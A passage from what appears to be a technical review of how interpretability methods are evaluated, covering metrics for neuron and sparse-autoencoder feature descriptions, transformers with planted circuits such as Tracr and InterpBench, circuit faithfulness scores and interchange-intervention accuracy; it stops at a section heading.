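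Chen and colleagues tried only one random dictionary, and the comparison runs used a different training method from the one under test. The trained dictionary's result was −17.8 when measured against repeated runs of the same fine-tuning, but they did not make this comparison for the random dictionary. They also warn against converting such numbers into probabilities. With only four repeated runs, the smallest p-value they can justify is one in five, however far the result is from those runs.

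The trained dictionary was still needed to describe the change. Among the connections that disappeared after fine-tuning but survived in the reinforcement-learning runs, 63 per cent of the weight led to a single latent, which responds to numbers, blank space and formatting marks. Random directions would not have produced a latent with such a clear description. It is less certain that the description explains anything about the model's behaviour. When Chen and colleagues switched off the latents that had fed into this one, it was affected at least as strongly in the fine-tuned model as in the original.

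## Scores for neuron descriptions when the description is made wrong

Randomising a network or the dictionary fitted to it changes many things at once. A narrower test is to keep the neuron the same and make only its description wrong, by a known amount. If the original description was right, a sound metric should score the altered one lower.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics this way. Each metric is a formula applied to the same two lists of numbers, so they could treat all 18 alike. One list gives the neuron's activation on each input. The other records whether the described concept is present in that input, according to a labelled dataset, paid raters or another model. The formulas work equally well for SAE latents and linear probes.

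### A neuron for pets

Their introductory example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so the correct description is "pet". Let $A$ be the set of images that activate the neuron and $C$ the set that contain the concept. Three common metrics are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|},$$

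where IoU stands for intersection over union. Three images activate the neuron, so $|A| = 3$ throughout. The first three columns of numbers count images, and the scores follow from them. For "animal", for example, precision is 3 divided by 6.

| Description | Images that fit | Fit and activate the neuron | Fit or activate the neuron | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
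| Animal | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

"Pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all get perfect precision. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than every other description.

Recall matters because the usual human evaluation measures only recall. Raters see the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits them. They don't see images that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, such as a bear, so they have no reason to mark down "animal" for being too broad. Descriptions of language model features have the same problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description covering every "stop" still scored highly.

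### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues made a test for each of the two kinds of error. In the *missing-labels test*, they delete each of the concept's labels with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the *extra-labels test*, they keep all the correct labels and add false ones at random, which imitates a description that is too broad. If $m$ of the $n$ inputs contain the concept, each of the others gets a false label with probability $m/(n-m)$, so the number of labels doubles on average.

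They rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and count the share of neurons whose score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes only if its average share exceeds 90 per cent on both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

The real neurons came from eight set-ups. Six were vision models, and two were the final layers of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. Each neuron in those layers predicts one token, so its correct description is known. The table shows the average share of real neurons whose score fell.

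| Metric | Labels missing | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| AUC, predicting activity from the labels | 95% | 59% | Fail |
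| AUC, predicting the labels from activity | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| Difference in mean activation with and without the concept | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64% | 49% | Fail |

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. A share near 50 per cent is a clear failure. Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so precision falls about as often as it rises.

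Two of the five passing metrics, F1 and IoU, always rank descriptions in the same order, because F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. The averages also obscure a failure on the final layer of a network trained to recognise places, where F1 and IoU fell for only 57 per cent of neurons when labels were missing, and AUPRC for 84 per cent. Only Pearson correlation and cosine similarity fell for more than 90 per cent of neurons in all eight set-ups.

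The verdicts hardly depend on the small required drop of 0.001. On one image classifier, all five metrics still exceeded 90 per cent with a required drop of 0.01.

Random errors might differ from the mistakes in real descriptions, so Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random labels with real categories from a dictionary of word meanings. One test used the next broader category and the other used the largest narrower one. The researchers call the results essentially identical. The same five metrics passed, but some failures became milder. For example, the share for balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on active and inactive inputs, rose from 0 to 65 per cent in the test with real broader categories. A real category may more than double the number of labels, and larger errors are easier to detect.

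### Why a rare concept hides the error

Most of the failures come from inputs that neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 images, a concept appears in 100 of them, and a neuron is active on exactly those. The extra-labels test adds about 100 false labels, so half the labels are wrong. IoU falls from 1 to 100/200 = 0.5.

The first kind of AUC in the table is the chance that a random active image has a higher label than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. Only 100 of the 99,900 inactive images now tie with the active ones, so the area is

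$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{100}{99{,}900} \approx 0.9995 .$$

A description that is wrong half the time scores only 0.0005 lower. Accuracy also falls, by exactly the share of inputs that contain the concept. If that share is 10 per cent or more, every metric except recall detects the extra labels. But each ImageNet class covers only 0.1 per cent of the images, and many SAE latents are active just as rarely.

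Top-and-random sampling makes even a sound metric fail. Early automatic scores for language models, including the simulation score that Bricken and colleagues used on their one-layer model, use a small sample made up of half highly active inputs and half random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. A false label can affect the score only if it falls on one of the 25 random inputs. For a concept present in 1 per cent of inputs, the chance of that is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22 per cent, and in their simulation the correlation fell in 23 per cent of cases. For a concept ten times rarer, the chance is 2.5 per cent, and the correlation fell in 2.7 per cent of cases.

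Detection and fuzzing, the scores that barely separated trained from randomised Pythia models, have a similar weakness if their inactive passages are random. One remedy is to choose inactive passages that resemble the active ones, as Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. This works only if the dataset contains suitable passages. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the text follows "Hello", the description "Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check of some of that study's latents, about half of the descriptions were nearly perfect by F1, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

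### Neurons whose function is known

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each metric ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones. They used neurons with a known function, mostly in final layers, and scored every neuron against every candidate description. A metric that always ranks the correct pairs first gets 1, and guessing gets about 0. Averaged over ten setups, Pearson correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test, and recall scored 0.67.

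Metrics' scores depend heavily on how wrong the incorrect descriptions are. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, recall scored 0.999 when the candidate descriptions were the classes. After the researchers added 400 broader categories and corresponding neurons, recall fell to 0.08, while Pearson correlation fell only to 0.94. Both metrics would have looked excellent if tested against unrelated descriptions, just as the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire looks best when patients are either severely depressed or not depressed at all.

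Cosine similarity has a separate fault, which the pets example can show. The neuron's activations are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and their cosine similarity is 1 with "pet" and 0.71 with "animal". Adding 1 to every activation gives (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1). The similarities become

$$\text{pet: } \frac{6}{\sqrt{15}\,\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.89, \qquad \text{animal: } \frac{9}{\sqrt{15}\,\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.95,$$

so the wrong description wins. The next layer can subtract the constant again, so the change need not affect anything the network does. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of neurons that detect features of birds, cosine similarity's score on the ranking test fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other metric's score changed. Pearson correlation is cosine similarity with each list's average subtracted first, which removes the problem. They recommend it instead.

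### Accurate descriptions that are still not enough

A description that fits one latent well can also fit many others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 latents from two language models that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. The metrics above can't detect this because they score one latent at a time. McCann proposes giving a language model the description and testing whether it can distinguish texts that activate the latent from texts that activate a similar one. This would cost roughly 32 times as much as an ordinary detection score.

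Part of this problem is the familiar one that descriptions can be too broad. According to the experts' notes, some of the "plural nouns" latents are active mainly in algebraic or scientific text. The label is too broad for those latents, so F1 would fall even without comparing latents. McCann's score adds the most information when several latents are active on nearly the same text. Even then, a shared label is a fault only if someone uses it to identify one particular latent.

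Both tests also concern only the inputs that activate a neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, distinguishes this from the claim that the neuron plays a causal role in how the network handles the concept, and tests that claim by intervening on the neuron. A metric could pass both label tests and still give a perfect score to Chanin's SAE with the shuffled decoder. Oikarinen and colleagues consider descriptions of a neuron's effects equally important but leave them outside their framework.

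### Later practice

The same group was the first to apply its recommendation with human raters, in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at CVPR in 2026 as *Beyond Top Activations*. Pearson correlation needs a label for every image, which would cost about $600 per description with three raters per image. Raters' mistakes also have a larger effect when the concept is rare. At the 13 per cent error rate the study measured, a single rater looking for a concept present in 50 of 50,000 images would correctly mark about 43 images as containing it and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The original tests used true labels throughout, so they don't show how well a metric works when labels contain such errors.

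The group mostly showed raters the images likely to affect the correlation, meaning strongly activating images that a low-compute image model also matched to the description. They then gave each image a weight of $p/q$, where $p$ is its chance of selection in a uniform sample and $q$ is its actual chance. Top-and-random sampling lacks this correction. Together with a better way of combining the ratings, this weighted sampling cut the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

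Other researchers have only partly adopted the recommendation. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) still judges descriptions by their similarity to the correct label and by the neuron's average activation rate. Many studies generate images from the description and test whether the neuron responds more to them than to images from a dataset. These studies label every dataset image as lacking the concept, even those that contain it. A metric that is insensitive to missing labels is little affected by this, but for the same reason it can't penalise a description that is too narrow.

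*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) discusses a neuron that responds to cartons. Other methods may label it "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. The paper's main scores are average activation on generated images and the second kind of AUC, though it also reports a Pearson correlation. Generated pictures of cats in cartons should activate this neuron strongly, so average activation and AUC could be as high for "cat in carton" as for "carton".

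*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also reports both kinds of score. Its method repeatedly proposes descriptions and keeps the one whose generated images activate the neuron most. The paper compares this method with three others on several networks. The results below are averages over 100 neurons in a network trained to recognise places.

| Method | AUC on generated images | Pearson correlation on real images |
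|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.057 |

Describe-and-Dissect ties for last place by AUC but comes first by correlation. LINE had the highest AUC on all six combinations of network and training data and the highest correlation on four. Its AUC is less independent than its correlation, because LINE selects descriptions by nearly the same quantity that AUC measures. The correlations are also limited, because their labels come from an image model's judgement of how well each picture matches the description, and the correlations are all close to zero.

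## Networks with planted circuits

Some neurons have a known function, but nobody knows the correct circuit for a trained network. Researchers therefore test circuit metrics on networks they build around a chosen circuit. They can write the weights directly, which makes the circuit certain, but the resulting network is unrealistic. Training a network to follow a program produces a more realistic one, with less certainty about its circuit.

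### A program compiled into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Transformers alternate between attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The compiler's input language has one kind of instruction for each. Their main example calculates, at every position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It has three lines:

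1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives each position a 1 if it holds an "x" and a 0 if not. Each position can do this alone, so the line becomes an MLP layer.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` picks out, for each position, that position and all the earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the 1s and 0s over the positions picked out. The second and third lines together become one attention head.

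For the text "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the third gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

An attention head decides how much weight position $i$ gives to position $j$. Leaving aside a marker at the start of the text, the compiled head uses

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{100\,s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_{ik}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the second line picks out $j$ for $i$ and 0 otherwise. The factor of 100 makes the weight on every other position practically zero. The third position therefore gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the first three, and a second matrix writes the weighted average into a slot reserved for the answer.

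The compiled network stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions throughout the network, whereas trained networks usually spread a variable over many dimensions and reuse the same dimensions for several variables. Most of the compiled weights are zero, and whole layers do nothing. A method could find the circuit by looking for nonzero weights, which would not help with a real language model.

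### Training a network to follow a program

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks with known circuits but ordinary-looking weights. They start with a network compiled from a program, and a new transformer with some spare attention heads. They assign each working part of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of the new transformer, choosing heads at random. They then train the transformer on pairs of inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$, and penalise three kinds of error.

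The first penalty comes from interchange intervention training, an existing technique. The researchers run the program on the base input but give one variable the value it would have had on the source input. They make the same swap in the network component assigned to that variable, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. If the base is "xacx" and the source is "aaxa", swapping `is_x` replaces 1, 0, 0, 1 with 0, 0, 1, 0, so the network should output 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4.

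This penalty doesn't control what the spare components do. For example, a network meant to compute $3x+2$ could output A + B − C, where component A computes $3x+2$ and the spare components B and C each compute $x$. B and C cancel, so every output is correct, and every swap of A gives the predicted result. But with a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping B alone changes the output from 5 to 8, so a component outside the supposed circuit affects the answer.

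The strict version adds a second penalty to prevent this. It swaps a component $V$ that has no role in the program and penalises any departure from the correct answer $y_b$ for the base input:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{output on } b \text{ with } V \text{ taken from } s\big).$$

The third penalty is for wrong answers when nothing is swapped.

The collection has 86 networks. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs, and GPT-4 wrote 26 of those programs. The other network follows a simplified version of a published circuit from GPT-2 small for identifying who receives something in a sentence. Most of the experiments use 16 of the compiled programs.

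### Checking that the circuit is there

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until swapping components, inside or outside the circuit, always gave the right result on the validation data. They then measured how often swapping each component changed the output. Most components outside the circuits never changed the output, and the most influential one did so 9 per cent of the time. In 11 of the 16 networks, every component inside the circuit changed the output essentially every time. Networks trained without the strict penalty often had influential components outside the circuit.

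These checks swap one component at a time. Faithfulness is usually measured by ablating everything outside the circuit at once, and the planted circuits did much worse on that test. When the researchers replaced all the outside components with their average activations, the networks still gave the right output 79 per cent of the time on average, and nine of the 16 were below 90 per cent. When they used zeros instead, the average was 72 per cent. With average activations, the network trained on the "x" program gave no answers within 0.05 of the correct value, the threshold for counting as right. Only 29 per cent of its answers were within 0.1, which is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1.

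A circuit that is correct by one standard can get the worst possible score by another. Gupta and colleagues suggest this happens because ablating many components at once pushes the activations far from those that occurred in training. The components outside the circuit might also have learned to compensate for one another, which swapping one at a time would not reveal. To discourage this in the 69 networks added later, the researchers swapped a random half of the outside components together during training. Until someone separates these explanations, a low faithfulness score for one of the original 16 circuits is not clear evidence against the metric. Compiled networks are better for testing metrics because there is no doubt about what they compute.

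### Scoring damaged and padded circuits

Researchers can use a planted circuit to test a metric without running a discovery method. They score the true circuit, versions of it with parts removed or added, and random circuits of the same size, then check whether the metric ranks them correctly.

Suppose a network has six parts, and each contributes a fixed amount to the network's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. A adds 6, B adds 2, C subtracts 3, and D, E and F add nothing, so the whole network's preference is 5. The true circuit is A, B and C. C belongs in it because it affects the network's output, even though it works against the right answer. If ablating a part sets its contribution to zero, faithfulness is the circuit's preference divided by 5.

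| Circuit | Preference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True circuit (A, B, C) | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B removed | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C removed | 8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| D added | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Three random parts, average of all 20 choices | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

A metric that treats higher faithfulness as better ranks the circuit without C above the true one. Ranking circuits by how close their faithfulness is to 1 puts the true circuit first but ties it with the padded one, so the metric also needs to account for circuit size.

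A single random circuit would be a poor control here. A circuit made up of part A and any two idle parts has a faithfulness of 1.2, which is closer to 1 than the faithfulness of the true circuit with B removed. The average faithfulness over all 20 choices of random circuit is much further from 1.

The ranking also depends on the ablation. Suppose B adds 2 on every input, while the contributions of A and C average zero across inputs. If ablation replaces each part's contribution with its average, B still contributes 2 after removal. The usual formula subtracts the score of an empty circuit, which is now 2, so the circuit without B scores $(5-2)/(5-2) = 1$, the same as the true circuit.

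### How the ablation changes the answer

The "x" program has a part like B. Its attention head needs each letter's position, which it gets directly from the input. Positions are the same for every text of a given length, so replacing this connection's activations with those from another text of that length does no damage. Replacing them with zeros removes the positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the connection belongs to the circuit when the replacement is zeros, but not when it is activations from another text.

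This explained why three circuit-discovery methods had not fully recovered the compiled circuits in earlier research. The methods ablated by substituting activations from other inputs, but the answer key listed the connections needed when ablation uses zeros. After Miller and colleagues changed the key to match the methods' type of ablation, and made two of the methods score connections instead of components, all three perfectly recovered both compiled circuits tested.

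The same problem affects scores on trained networks. Miller and colleagues re-examined the published GPT-2 circuit for identifying who receives something in a sentence. The original study reported that this circuit recovered 87 per cent of the network's preference for the right name. It ablated whole components at particular positions in the sentence, replacing their activations with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which is closer to how the circuit is defined, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. The score fell when they ablated at every position, and also when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average. The seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed all used different procedures.

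A circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full network's preference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 288 per cent. Some of the real sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can have a good average score even if it fits few individual sentences.

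Miller and colleagues don't recommend a single ablation, because the choice partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages keeps whatever is common to all the sentences, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit has to include the parts that make the model produce a name at all. This is a good reason to report the ablation with every score. It also means a planted circuit is a fair test only when its answer key and the metric use the same ablation.

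### Hypothesis tests on planted and published circuits

Shi and colleagues ran their hypothesis tests on the four circuits found in trained models and on two compiled circuits, one for the "x" program and one that reverses a sequence. In their three strictest tests, they checked whether the circuit performs as well as the full network, whether removing it leaves the rest unable to do the task, and whether it contains unnecessary connections.

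| Circuit | Matches the full network | Nothing relevant left outside | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identifying who receives something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

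The compiled circuits show that the tests don't reject every circuit, which makes the failures of the published circuits more informative. But two tiny networks are a small sample, and a test should also reject incorrect circuits. Damaging the compiled circuits by known amounts would show how much damage it takes before they fail.

To test for unnecessary connections, Shi and colleagues add a random path to a circuit, remove one of the new connections and record how much the score changes. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score typically changes when a useless connection is removed. If removing one of the circuit's own connections changes the score no more than that, the connection is probably unnecessary. They could remove about half of the connections in the later-year circuit without losing faithfulness, and about a fifth of those in the circuit for identifying who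 receives something.

Even the two published circuits that failed every strict test were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network's connections, presumably because a random circuit that large usually leaves out an important connection.

For the same two circuits, replacing the circuit's activations with those from an altered sentence did more damage than replacing the activations of the entire network. This result was harder to explain, and it did not occur when the activations were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

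### Comparing discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues used their 16 main networks to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of each removal, and a variant, EAP-IG, averages several gradients for a better estimate. The other two are versions of subnetwork probing, one that learns which components can be removed and one that learns which connections can be.

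Each method's score is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. The table compares the methods' scores across the 16 networks. The middle column is the probability that ACDC scores higher on one randomly chosen network than the other method does on another.

| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
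|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Earlier research on published circuits had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, so the planted circuits revealed a difference that the published ones had not. The last row is less convincing, because a probability of 0.54 is close to a tie and its p-value would not be significant after correcting for the ten pairs of methods compared. The non-significant result for EAP-IG also does not show that it is as good as ACDC.

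EAP's poor result may also be partly due to how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, perhaps because the networks had been trained until they got every answer right. Small gradients would handicap EAP, which relies on gradients, however well it works on ordinary networks.

### MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a larger benchmark that includes one planted network. It follows a known circuit for identifying who receives something, and they trained it in the style of InterpBench. The other four networks are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, so nobody knows their correct circuits. For these, the benchmark relies on faithfulness, which it measures at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network's connections. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share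 $k$ of the connections, its two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full network's, so lower is better. In the six-part example, CPR's approach would favour leaving out C, but CMD's would not. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims legitimate, but only CMD suits a researcher who wants to know everything the network does.

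The table gives results for the same task in three networks.

| Method | Planted network, area under the curve (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
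| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP for whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact effect of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

EAP approximates the effect of removing a connection. Strangely, calculating that effect exactly (bottom row) does worse than a random ranking on the planted network but best of all on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why the exact calculation doesn't always do best. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and the effect of removing one connection may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many. Neither reason explains why it does so well on GPT-2.

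The circuit in GPT-2 isn't known, so a good CMD could mean that the exact method found the right connections or that CMD rewards something else. Researchers could help settle this by calculating CMD on the planted network too and checking whether it ranks the methods in the same order as the area under the curve does.

Researchers still work mostly without planted circuits. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) recommends EAP-IG as the default method and reports six kinds of check instead of one faithfulness score. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 and tested it on seven new tasks. The circuits it found had faithfulness scores from 0.83 to nearly 1, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

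For six of the tasks, Khadka also compared the circuits with components that earlier researchers had named. The circuits contained 42 of the 44 components, and had between 480 and 1,175 connections. This check penalises only omissions, so a circuit that included everything would have scored 44 out of 44.

### Comparing one circuit with another

A different problem arises when researchers compare circuits from two networks to see whether the networks use the same mechanism. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026), Sheng and Fu studied transformers trained to suggest the next step in short logical proofs. They chose the proof rules, but training determined the circuits, so the correct circuits were unknown.

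Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary network with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. The two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.67, which suggests a largely shared mechanism. But many heads were tied, and the software had broken ties by taking the heads in numerical order. When they broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.03.

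If 100 heads tie for first place in both networks, taking the first ten each time gives identical lists. Choosing ten at random for each network gives about one head in common and an index of about 0.05.

Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections, which amounts to a known-groups test of the overlap score. Two circuits extracted from the same network should overlap more than circuits from different networks, and they did, with an index of 0.78 to 0.80 against 0.16. However, random selections scored 0.75 to 0.77 within the same network and 0.155 across networks, so nearly all of the apparent difference was also present in the baselines. The two baselines used different sampling rules, but reporting only the raw scores would have greatly overstated what they showed.

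### Whether planted circuits are too clean

A metric that works on the tidy, artificial circuits in all of these benchmarks might still fail on a circuit that a network learned on its own. Lindner and colleagues accept this for compiled networks and call such evaluations "a minimum bar". InterpBench's networks are less artificial, but they are still tiny and each performs only one task.

Its planted circuits also stand out far more than a published one does, so a metric that can pick them out may not pick out the published one. In the planted network for identifying who receives something, swapping a typical component of the circuit changed the answer 99 per cent of the time, and swapping one outside it almost never did. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, where components in the published circuit had an average effect of 2.8 per cent, against 0.9 per cent for those outside.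 Some outside components mattered more than some inside. They left out the first MLP layer, which has a very large effect but isn't classified as inside or outside the published circuit.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the networks built by Gupta and colleagues resemble ordinarily trained ones more than compiled networks do. For the "x" program, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of their network and the compiled one with that of an ordinarily trained network, using a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions. The compiled network scored 6.87 and theirs scored 0.16. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network and recorded how accuracy changed as it removed more components. Averaged over five programs, the correlation between these changes and those in the ordinary networks was 0.80 for their networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones.

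These figures show that trained networks look more natural than compiled ones, but they don't show that the trained networks' circuits resemble learned circuits. Networks trained without the strict penalty did slightly better on both measures (0.12 and 0.86), even though components outside their intended circuits affected the output.

The scores that Mueller and colleagues published for ten discovery methods and a random baseline give a rough idea of whether methods rank similarly on planted and ordinary networks. The ranking on the planted network has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ranking on Qwen but only 0.12 with the ranking on GPT-2, which rises to 0.50 without the exact method. The rankings on the two ordinary networks have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. These numbers are imprecise because there are so few methods, and they mix two kinds of score. Still, the planted network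 does not look much less representative of the ordinary networks than they are of each other.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in their small networks won't give faithful results in large ones either. That is plausible but not guaranteed, because a method may rely on something that only ordinary networks have, such as larger gradients.

Making a planted network more realistic can change how it works. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled network for sorting numbers so that its variables had to share dimensions, as they do in trained networks. They changed only how the layers read and write information, and penalised any departure from the original activations. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its activations had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It had apparently stored each number's target position as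 a single quantity instead of using a separate dimension for each possible position. The program it was compiled from therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked.

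## Causal scores on networks that lack the mechanism

Planted circuits are rare, so researchers usually have to propose an algorithm for an ordinary network and test whether the network follows it. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) became popular for this because it measures how swapping activations affects the output, whereas a probe only reads the activations. A swap that changes the output as predicted looks like much better evidence than an accurate probe. But to pass a known-groups test, IIA must also stay low when the network doesn't contain the algorithm.

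### One swap on an equality task

The standard example is a task about two pairs of objects. The network should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one pair matches. One hypothesis is that the network first computes whether the left pair matches, stores the result, and then compares it with the right pair. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then repeats the base run, replacing the activations thought to hold the left pair's result with those from the source run.

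| Run | Left pair | Right pair | Correct or predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, B | Match | Match | Yes |
| Source: C, D, E, F | Differ | Differ | Yes |
| Base, with the left result from the source | Differ | Match | No |

Both ordinary runs give yes, so a network that answers no after the swap can't simply be repeating an answer from one of them. IIA is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted:

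$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{v \leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ with activations $V$ taken from source $s$, and $A_{v \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap of its variable $v$. The bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 if not. If pairs match half the time, a swap that had no effect on a network that solves the task would still agree with the prediction half the time. A score of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance here.

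The hard part is deciding what to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that outputs yes only if both inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons holds a mixture of them. It then adds the neurons and outputs yes if the sum is above 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Taking the first input from the source should change the output to yes, but swapping the first neuron gives a sum of only about 1.54, so the output stays no. If the researcher undoes the rotation before each swap and restores it afterwards, every swap gives the correct output.

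An alignment map does the same job in larger networks. It converts the activations into new coordinates, and after the researcher swaps some of these, the inverse map converts the result back. Geiger and colleagues used rotations, which are linear, and trained them so that the network's output after a swap matched the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stayed fixed. IIA therefore depends on a trained component, just as a probe's accuracy does.

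They also ran an early version of the randomised-network test. On the equality task, training the rotation could not raise IIA above chance in small random networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took the experiment as a check that the method can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result for large layers weakens that conclusion, because it suggests that what the method can construct depends on how much random structure there is to search.

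### Why any network can match any algorithm

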